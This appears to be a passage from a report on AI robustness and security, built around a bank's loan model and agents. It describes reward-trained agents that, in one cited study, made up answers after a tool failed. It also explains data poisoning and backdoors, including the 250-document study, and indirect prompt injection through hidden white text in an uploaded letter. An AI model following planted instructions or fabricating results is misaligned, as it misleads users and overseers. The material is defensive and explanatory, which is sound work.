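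Performance monitoring is one of the framework's sixteen components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may set its measures, alarm thresholds and escalation rules according to a system's possible consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. This matters for agents because one that handles 9,999 payments correctly and sends the next one, for £5 million, to a stranger is still 99.99% accurate. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements, and the April guidance states that banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it.

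### Testing on unseen places, periods and groups

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of records kept out of training. If the bank does this, both sets of records come from the same branches and years of low interest rates, so the test cannot show how the model performs elsewhere or later. A better test is to keep a whole branch, the most recent year or an entire type of customer out of training, and then test the model on those records.

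A model's accuracy can fall a lot when real conditions differ from training. In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one, the task is to find tumour tissue in microscope slides of lymph nodes from five hospitals. A model trained on slides from three of the hospitals was about 93 per cent accurate on other slides from those three, but only about 70 per cent accurate on slides from a hospital that was not in its training data. Several training methods designed to cope with such shifts did no better.

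Testing at another site can also reveal poor performance in a product already in wide use. Epic, a large medical records software company, sold American hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score 63 per cent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all stays. The two sets of figures used different definitions of when sepsis began, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would still have expected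 much better performance than Michigan found.

### Watching inputs for drift

A bank cannot test a model on next year's customers before releasing it, and it learns slowly how well the model performs on them. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5 per cent over 12 months. The bank must wait until the year ends to compare the actual number of defaults with the expected five. In the meantime, it can check whether its customers still resemble those in the training data.

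The usual measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts customers into groups, takes each group's share of the training data, pᵢ, and of the live data, qᵢ, and computes

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and above 0.25 a substantial one.

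Suppose the bank has three types of customer, and the model's accuracy for each type stays the same while the mix changes:

| Customer type | Share of training data | Share of live data | Accuracy | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 95% | 0.102 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 90% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 40% | 70% | 0.139 |

On the training mix, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 88.5 per cent. On the live mix it is 83.5 per cent, so errors have risen by more than two-fifths, from 11.5 to 16.5 per cent of decisions. But the index is only 0.24, just under the usual alarm level. If one more customer in a hundred were type C instead of type A, the index would be 0.27 and would trigger the alarm, although accuracy would be only a quarter of a point lower.

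The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, calls any value above 0.2 significant, so a hospital with these figures would investigate where a bank might not. Chance can also move a value near the cut-off from one side to the other. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a change that put the average index for one attribute above 0.25, but the index was below 0.25 in 27.5 per cent of the simulated datasets.

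*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) argues for statistical tests over fixed cut-offs because tests control the rate of false alarms. But with the very large samples that banks hold, a test can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore doubt the value of significance tests here, though they also find the rule-of-thumb cut-offs hard to justify.

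Even with a better cut-off, the index would measure only how much the mix of customers has changed, not whether the change does any harm. If the live shares were 65, 30 and 5 per cent, the index would be about 0.25, slightly higher than in the table. But accuracy would have risen to 92 per cent, because the bank would have more customers whose outcomes the model predicts well and fewer whose outcomes it predicts badly.

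The index also does not detect concept shift, because its formula uses only inputs. Suppose the customer mix stays at 50, 30 and 20 per cent while higher interest rates cut accuracy by ten percentage points for every type. Overall accuracy falls to 78.5 per cent, worse than in the table, but the index is zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that such measures can remain stable while customers suffer from inflation or higher interest rates. A bank therefore needs to track early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments, alongside the index.

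### Recognising unfamiliar inputs and abstaining

Drift measures describe a whole population, while out-of-distribution detection assesses each input separately. A detector scores how unfamiliar the input is, and the system passes any input that scores above a cut-off to a person for a decision.

A model's confidence does not reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. Suppose an applicant with no missed payments owes five times a year's income because of a mortgage, and the training records contain only people who owe less than one year's income. The loan formula gives z = −3 + 4 × 5 = 17, a default risk of more than 99.9999 per cent. The formula has extended a line far beyond its data, and the bank has no evidence about such borrowers. A detector that measured the applicant's distance from the nearest training records would send the case to a clerk. For images or text, researchers instead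 measure the distance between the model's internal representations of inputs.

Such a detector would not help with type C customers, who are familiar because they made up a fifth of the training data. The bank could instead abstain from automated decisions where the model's estimates tend to be unreliable. If it referred every type C application to a clerk, accuracy on the remaining decisions would be 92.5 per cent. But clerks would have to handle 40 per cent of applications instead of the planned 20, so abstention creates the most work when conditions change.

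The approach also needs informative confidence scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination. Calibration means that an agent's confidence matches its success rate. For example, it completes about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it assigns 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination means that its confidence is higher on tasks it completes than on those it fails. An agent that is 80 per cent confident about every task and completes 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users choose which tasks to check.

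Detectors can also become less reliable when conditions differ from training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, performed poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

### Retraining and feedback loops

If only the customer mix has changed, the bank can retrain on its old records and weight each one by qᵢ / pᵢ. Records of type A customers would count 0.6 times, type B once and type C twice. This needs no new outcomes, but it assumes that today's type C customers are like those in the records. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) observe in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that established methods correct only for differences recorded in the data. If the new type C customers also have less secure jobs, and the bank doesn't ask about jobs, its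 weights won't correct for this. They propose calculating how bad performance could get for a given strength of the unrecorded factors.

After a concept shift, the bank needs new loan outcomes, but it never sees them for applicants it refuses. Suppose it refuses a group whose default risk the model estimates at 23 per cent, but who would now default at a rate of 12 per cent. The bank can discover this by approving a small random sample of the group, though a few of those loans will go bad. If 12 out of 100 borrowers defaulted, that would be strong evidence against the model's estimate, because a true rate of 23 per cent would produce 12 or fewer defaults less than 1 per cent of the time.

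Using a model can also change the relation between inputs and outcomes that it learned in training. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that using a predictor in decisions can cause this concept shift even if the inputs stay the same. For example, the bank might offer a gentler payment plan to borrowers with high estimated risk. Fewer of them then default, and a model retrained on the results rates similar borrowers as safe. If the bank withdraws the plan because of these ratings, defaults rise again. To avoid this, the bank has to record which borrowers received the plan and account for this in training. Article 15 does not specify how to deal with such loops.

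### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it favours common types of customer. Group distributionally robust optimisation, usually shortened to group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group fares worst:

min over θ of max over g ∈ G of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P_g [ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, G is the set of groups, P_g is the distribution of cases in group g, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows with the size of an error. E means the average over the group's cases. The training algorithm gives each group an importance, then repeatedly raises it for groups with high loss and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss weighted by importance.

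The method offers a guarantee that holds when the mix of groups changes. Average loss over any mix cannot exceed the worst group's loss, so a limit on the worst group's loss also limits the average. Suppose the method changed the bank's accuracy on the three groups from 95, 90 and 70 per cent to 88, 86 and 80. Overall accuracy would fall from 88.5 to 85.8 per cent on the training mix, which is the tension NIST mentions, but rise from 83.5 to 84.2 per cent on the live mix. Whether an accuracy gap between groups is also unfair is a separate question.

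Group DRO's results in WILDS roughly match this reasoning. On a task of spotting toxic online comments, where the groups were known in advance, it raised accuracy for the worst group from about 56 to 70 per cent and lowered the average by about two points. It gave no improvement on the slides from an unseen hospital, since that hospital was not among the groups in training. The method can also fail with large neural networks, which can fit every training example almost perfectly and so leave no group with high error for it to correct. Sagawa and colleagues had to limit how closely the networks fit the training data for it to work well.

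### Evidence from language models and agents

Developers train language models on such varied text that the models handle well many shifts that would defeat a small model. But when a company trains one further for its own users, it can become sensitive to who those users are. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested this with real prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They trained 81 small models on prompts from one period, user group or region, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of a model trained on prompts from the test setting.

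Models trained on earlier months lost 44 per cent of comparisons and won 37 per cent. Those trained on a different user group or region lost 88 per cent and won at most 2 per cent. An answer can lose by being only slightly worse, so these rates don't measure falls in accuracy. But the results add to the doubts about drift measures. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, scoring 0.61 against 0.54 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, yet models trained on a different user group lost twice as often as those trained on earlier months. This may be partly because both models in the comparisons over time had trained on data from the same early months.

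Agents can face changes in their tools as well as their users. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer map and arithmetic questions with software tools, and then changed the tools. In one test, a tool kept its familiar name but its description included an instruction not to use it. In another, a tool's response included an instruction to use a different one. A third test reversed the order in which the agent had to call two tools. A model trained by imitating correct examples was 50, 45 and 28 percentage points less accurate on the three tests than under unchanged conditions. When an essential tool failed and there was no alternative, the model reported that it could not do the task in only 0.2 per cent of cases, down from 12 per cent before this training.

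A model trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, handled misleading names and redirections better. But when the essential tool failed, it often noted the failure and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution.

Training the imitating model on data in which 30 per cent of the examples contained disturbances shrank its losses on the three tests to 4, 5 and 10 points. It also refused the impossible task 99.6 per cent of the time, and its small losses on the other tests suggest that it had not learned to refuse everything. However, each kind of disturbance in the training data mainly reduced failures of the same kind. When fatal errors were the only disturbances included, the model refused correctly 99.2 per cent of the time but still lost more than 30 points on each of the other tests. The training broadened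 the conditions the model could handle but did not give it a general ability to handle new ones.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) studied slower changes by having language model agents run a simulated company for 132 months, with conditions turning from good to bad around months 40 to 60. The human player built up more than $150 million in cash before the downturn. Only one agent, based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, built a comparable reserve and survived the change. Most of the others had kept close to their initial $15 million, and most failures came around months 40 to 60.

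Better models do not seem to solve the problem quickly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy after a disturbance by its accuracy before, capped at 1. The disturbances are rephrased instructions, harmless changes to the environment such as reordered fields, and faults such as a tool that doesn't respond. On this scale, the bank's fall from 88.5 to 83.5 per cent would score 0.94. An agent that failed 70 per cent of its tasks in both conditions would score 1, so the ratio is informative only alongside accuracy.

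The best agents of late 2026 are much stronger than the models in these experiments, so the size of the losses may not apply to them. The conditions they face are probably still hard to foresee, because agents help to create them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent's actions can change its environment and start feedback loops, while its tools change and its stored memories go out of date.

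### Whether a general-purpose model can be robust

The bank knows what its loan model is for, so it can list the conditions worth testing, such as other branches, a recession or a new type of customer. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list, because the same model may answer a tax question in Portuguese, repair old software and run a payments agent.

No model can be robust in literally all conditions, because those would include one in which every correct answer is reversed. A workable requirement therefore has to specify a set of conditions and how much performance a model may lose in them. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear who should decide either.

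The question largely does not arise in EU law, because Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, which have an intended purpose. The JRC brief notes that the standards requested for high-risk systems exclude the Act's duties for general-purpose models but should cover systems that contain such a model. This division is reasonable, but it leaves ensuring robustness to the provider of the finished system, such as a lending tool. That provider may be unable to inspect or retrain the model inside the system, and the model's supplier may change it without notice. The OCC's framework suggests that banks reassess a system after material changes, which they can do only if they know about the changes.

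Developers could reasonably be required to test for conditions common to almost every use, such as rephrased requests and tool timeouts. Rabanser and colleagues' three ratios could serve as a minimum standard for agents. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents' rankings, and decisions about whether to deploy them, vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. A developer free to choose all of these could probably find a combination that its model passes, so someone else would have to choose the tests.

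It is easier to specify what a model should do when it cannot complete a task. An agent that has lost an essential tool should stop and report the loss, whether it is booking a flight or reconciling accounts. The experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that developers can train this behaviour directly. NIST's definition of robustness allows for such a requirement because it includes limiting harm in unexpected settings.

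## Protecting models from manipulation, poisoning and theft

A bank's loan model can cope well with ordinary changes, such as rising interest rates or a new type of customer, and still fail badly against an attacker who studies it to find the change that does the most damage. Defences against attack therefore have to deal with the worst case.

### Attacks by stage and by goal

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. It classifies each attack by whether it happens during training or use, what the attacker controls and knows, and what the attacker wants. The attacker's goal may be to breach a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality (called "privacy" in the taxonomy). For generative models, which produce content such as text and images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, getting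 around the developer's restrictions on harmful use.

The table compares these attacks with Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act and the risks that TC260 listed in version 1.0 of China's framework.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Main goal | Article 15(5) | China, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Use | The input | Integrity | Adversarial examples | Adversarial attack |
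| Prompt injection through content | Use | A document or web page the model reads | Any of the four | Not named | Not named |
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Training | Some training records | Integrity or availability | Data poisoning | Poisoning in training data |
| Model poisoning | Training | A ready-made model that others build on | Integrity | Model poisoning | Tampering and backdoor injection |
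| Extraction of private data | Use | Questions put to the model | Privacy | Confidentiality attacks | Data leakage |
| Copying a model through its answers | Use | Questions put to the model | Privacy | Confidentiality attacks | Stealing |
| Theft of the weights file | Any | A server or staff account | Outside NIST's taxonomy | Confidentiality attacks | Stealing |

Article 15(5) requires providers, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, has a heading for each of these five tasks under each class of attack. If someone planted false records in a bank's loan data, for example, the bank might prevent further damage by restricting who can edit the files, detect the false records by comparing them with bank statements, respond by halting retraining, and resolve the problem by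 deleting the records and training again. It could also control the damage in advance by capping the loans the model can approve alone.

Neither the Act nor version 1.0 of China's framework names prompt injection. Article 15(5) of the Act probably covers it as an input designed to cause a mistake. The draft standard has a separate clause on threats to generative models.

Vassilev and colleagues and CEN-CENELEC both leave it to conventional cybersecurity to deal with attacks on the computers that run a model. A bank that has followed only these two texts may therefore have done nothing to stop a fraudster from copying the loan model's weights file with a stolen password. The bank also needs ordinary security standards for its servers and staff accounts.

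### Training on the worst input

The applicant who moved his debts to a cousin found an input that the loan model handled badly. Adversarial training makes a model practise on such inputs. In the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2018, it solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The weights θ, input x, correct answer y and loss ℓ are defined as in group DRO, and the attacker may add any change δ up to size ε. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part finds the weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Group DRO has a similar structure, but its inner part finds the worst group of cases instead of the worst change to each case.

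Training alternates between altering the inputs and adjusting the model's weights. For each example, the computer nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if the total change exceeds ε, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input, which keeps its correct label. The repeated search makes training take several times as much computation.

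Suppose the bank's applicants can hide debts worth up to 0.3 of a year's income. The man who owes half a year's income and has one missed payment has an estimated risk of 45 per cent. If he later defaults, the loss, −ln p, is 0.80. Hiding the full 0.3 increases the loss most, lowering his estimated risk to 20 per cent and raising the loss to 1.62. Training on such cases makes the model rely less on debts and more on missed payments, which applicants cannot hide.

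Suppose the new formula is z = −2.6 + 2d + 1.4m. The estimate for the man is still 45 per cent if he reports his debts honestly. Hiding them lowers it only to 31 per cent, and the bank refuses him.

This protection can make the bank's estimates for honest applicants less accurate, because the new formula no longer makes full use of accurate information about their debts. Someone with a clean file who owes 0.45 of a year's income had an estimate of 23 per cent under the old formula and would have been refused. The new formula gives 15 per cent, so she gets the loan. If the old estimate was right, the bank has taken on a risk above its limit.

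The same trade-off appears in image recognition. Madry and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. With ordinary training, it correctly classified 95 per cent of unaltered photographs but about 4 per cent of those with tiny changes designed to fool it. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the altered photographs to 46 per cent but lowered accuracy on the unaltered ones to 87 per cent. A company that expected few attacks could reasonably prefer the ordinary model, but one that used the network to control entry to a building probably could not.

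Vassilev and colleagues add that training for adversarial robustness can also reduce fairness. They recommend measuring these properties together and rejecting any model if another is better on one property and no worse on the others.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing offers a proof, though a narrow one, that a stronger search would not find a harmful change. The system makes many copies of an input and adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It then runs the model on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

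Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change if an attacker moves the input by less than the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for 0.1 about −1.28.

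Suppose σ is 0.5 and a model recognises a stop sign in 90 per cent of the noisy copies and sees a speed limit sign in the other 10 per cent. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the noisy copies. Moving the original input by a distance r moves all the copies by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the stop sign's position from 1.28 to 1.28 − r/σ and raises the speed limit sign's from −1.28 to −1.28 + r/σ. The two meet when r/σ is 1.28, at a distance of 0.64. In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the system estimates them from thousands of copies and uses a cautious lower limit for p_A.

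Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the input. If each of a pixel's three colour values runs from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes all three by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee only covers distances up to 0.64, so it does not cover even that one-pixel change, let alone a sticker on the sign.

More noise can extend the guarantee but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues found that raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 per cent.

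Real attackers also use changes that lie well outside such limits. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was uncertain about, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than calculating minimal changes. A provider that tests only small, mathematically optimal changes could therefore miss the attacks it is most likely to face.

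Many defences first reported as effective have failed later tests. Cryptographers can prove that some codes are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning methods. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. In NIST's view, the proof supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

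CEN-CENELEC takes a similar position in the draft standard, which does not guarantee protection against all attacks and specifies events in a system's life that should trigger new tests. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is realistic given the state of the research, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reviews the documentation.

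### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who can add to the training data does not need to alter inputs later. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and developers usually notice the fall in accuracy. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Suppose someone adds records to the bank's files showing that every applicant whose debt ended in four particular digits repaid in full. The three-weight formula could not learn this rule, but a large neural network could, and it would then approve anyone who arranged for their debt to end in those digits.

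One defence against poisoning is to examine the data before training. In one early method, the developer trains the model with and without a record and discards the record if adding it lowers accuracy. This works against crude poisoning but can miss backdoors, which barely affect accuracy on ordinary cases. Other methods look for clusters of unusual records. Vassilev and colleagues report that these work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks.

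In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

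The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Larger models were no harder to poison than smaller ones in this experiment, although many people had assumed they would be because an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models also need more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

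The result undermines data checks that rely on percentages. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model trains on about 12 million documents and the largest on 260 million. A random sample of 100,000 documents would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents for the smallest model, but about a 9 per cent chance for the largest. A rule that accepted a dataset if less than 0.1 per cent of it was suspect could let through almost 260,000 bad documents in the largest dataset, about a thousand times as many as the attack needed.

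The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and companies now train models far larger than 13 billion weights. It is uncertain whether a similar number of documents could make such a model write insecure code, for example. But small numbers of poisoned samples were already a concern for other models. In GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the taxonomy, says an attacker can mount a poisoning attack by controlling a few dozen training samples.

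Inspection can easily miss a few poisoned documents, so it helps to control where data come from. Many large collections are lists of web addresses, and the pages can change after the publisher compiles the list. Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a well-known image collection by buying $60 worth of expired web domains.

A provenance check closes this route. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and includes it in the list. A developer who downloads the file computes the hash again and discards the file if the hashes differ. Matching hashes show that the file is the one the publisher saw, but it may already have been harmful then, so the developer still needs to consider who wrote it.

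Some defences guarantee that an attacker can't change a model's decision without poisoning a minimum number of records. In one, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 100 models vote on a loan and the result is 70 to approve and 30 to refuse, an attacker needs at least 20 poisoned records to produce a tie. Protection against 250 poisoned documents would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 models. A bank could train that many small loan models, but no company is likely to train that many large language models.

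Developers who start from someone else's model face a similar risk, because the supplier may have planted a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both further training by the customer and safety training. Most tools for reconstructing triggers are designed for fixed patterns, such as a small patch in an image, and may miss a trigger that depends on meaning. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its outputs can do.

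### Instructions hidden in content

The same advice applies to prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose the bank uses an agent to process loan applications, and an applicant uploads a letter with an instruction, in white type on a white background, to record his income as verified. A clerk would not notice the instruction, but the agent might follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection because a third party plants the text, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types it.

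The more an agent can do, the more harm a hidden instruction can cause. A chatbot may give a false summary, but an agent with access to email may forward private messages or send the same instruction to everyone in the address book. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy had only a two-paragraph section on the security of agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition that focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

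Developers can train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions over text in documents. They can also mark untrusted text with special formatting or use a second model to look for hidden instructions. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks, but Vassilev and colleagues conclude that none gives full protection.

Test results also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as NIST's testing centre was then called, reported tests on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, while new attacks developed for that model succeeded 81 per cent. Current models are different, but a low success rate for old attacks is still weak evidence that a model is safe.

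A stronger approach assumes that some hidden instructions will work and limits what they can achieve. For the loan agent, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. A model with no tools and no access to other files reads the applicant's letter. It may return only certain fields, such as income as a number and employment as one of five categories.
2. Ordinary software rejects anything else, including free text.
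3. A separate model, which never sees the letter, decides what to do with the fields.
4. The software allows only the actions this task needs. It can request a credit file but cannot send email or change another customer's record.
5. A clerk approves any payment.

The hidden instruction in the letter can still make the reading model report a false income, so the bank has to confirm the figure with the employer. But the instruction can no longer make the system pay a stranger, because no text from the letter reaches the part of the system that can take actions.

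This separation makes an agent somewhat less flexible. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system based on the same principle. The system completed 77 per cent of a standard set of agent tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That reduction seems acceptable for an agent that handles money. The separation is less useful when the task itself is to follow instructions in a document, such as carrying out a list of repairs that a customer has emailed.

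### Private data and copying through answers

Someone who can only ask a model questions may still learn about the people in its training data. Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, including email addresses and telephone numbers. An attacker may also work out whether a person's record was in the data, which would reveal the person's diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease.

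The main defence with a mathematical guarantee is differential privacy. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε is a privacy limit, unrelated to the ε in adversarial training. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a customer's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about a tenth. If ε is 8, the probability may rise almost 3,000-fold, so the guarantee alone provides very little protection. A claim to use differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

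Developers can achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one record can move the weights during training, then adding random noise to each adjustment. Both steps usually reduce accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend testing the trained model, for example by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether an attacker can detect them.

Differential privacy does not protect the model itself. If the bank's website displayed exact risk estimates, a rival could copy the loan formula with three made-up applications. An applicant with no debts and no missed payments gets 4.7 per cent, or z = −3. An applicant who owes a year's income and has no missed payments gets 73.1 per cent, or z = 1, so the weight on debts is 4. An applicant with one missed payment and no debts gets 10 per cent, or z = −2.2, so the weight on missed payments is 0.8.

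The bank could make this harder by showing only its decision and limiting the number of applications from each person. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get around such limits. Security can also conflict with explanation, because the bank would have less to tell refused applicants if it showed only its decision.

Large language models are hard to copy directly. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer of some commercial models through their public interfaces. But a competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes xAI's policy, which includes measures against large-scale extraction of the model's written reasoning for distillation.

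### Protecting the weights

Except for open models, most other protections for the most capable models depend on keeping the weights file secure, because anyone who steals it can remove the model's safeguards.

To prevent theft, the developer first limits access to the model's weights by keeping as few copies as possible, letting only named staff reach them, and requiring a second person to approve any transfer. Encrypting the weights makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so some developers use processors that keep them protected even from the machine's administrators. Developers also monitor for unusual access and large transfers.

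A limit on outgoing data makes model theft slower and easier to notice. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than 11 days at a megabyte per second. Such a limit suits a research cluster better than a popular service, because sending 100 bytes of text per second to each of a million people requires 100 megabytes per second, enough to copy the model in under three hours.

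The research organisation RAND proposed a common scale for this protection in 2024. Nevo and colleagues, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
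| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Each level includes protection against the attackers at lower levels. Defining levels by attacker makes policies easier to compare than listing tools would, because almost every company uses some kind of encryption and passwords.

### What companies promise and who can check

Naver is the only one of the twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* whose policy does not cover weight security. The other eleven policies differ considerably in how specific they are. This comparison uses the versions in force in December 2025, and some companies have since revised theirs.

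| Company | Main commitment on weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At its third safety level, strong protection against most attackers, including organised criminals, employees and untargeted state programmes |
| Google DeepMind | RAND-style level 2 for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks; level 3 or 4 for models that accelerate or automate AI research |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most criminal groups and insiders, with encrypted weights |
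| OpenAI | For models with "High" capability, six areas of practice, including access management and auditing |
| G42 | Four levels, the highest able to resist concerted attempts with state support |
| Meta | For critical risk, access for a few experts and protection as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Security it considers sufficient against a motivated non-state thief |
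| NVIDIA | Initial access for essential staff only, with rigorous security protocols |

Amazon and Cohere mainly describe their current security controls, and Magic promises measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models show dangerous abilities.

Some of the strongest commitments are less firm than they look. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it, so the company has not clearly promised to do so alone. G42's third and fourth levels differ little, because both require resistance to concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights. Meta's reference to what is commercially practicable lets it do less if protection proves expensive.

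Outsiders can check whether a company has published a commitment and how precise it is, but they can check very little about whether the company keeps it. Anthropic's policy calls for independent experts to test its defences, but commits the company to share the findings with its own management, not the public. Microsoft would use outside testers "where appropriate". A company can also honestly report no known theft when one has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

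The law gives the public only a little information about how developers protect their models from theft. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it lets them withhold details for security reasons. The EU code requires signatories to protect their models adequately against theft and to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can see more than the public.

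Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of the defences would help a thief. But a company could let an independent auditor test it against one of RAND's levels and publish only the level, the date and the result. The public would learn much more from this than from a policy, with almost no benefit to attackers. It would work best up to level 3, because a skilled commercial team can imitate a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee. Outsiders would have to take claims about levels 4 and 5 largely on trust unless a government agency did the testing, because no commercial team can fully imitate a major state's intelligence service.

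## Measuring fairness and screening training data for bias

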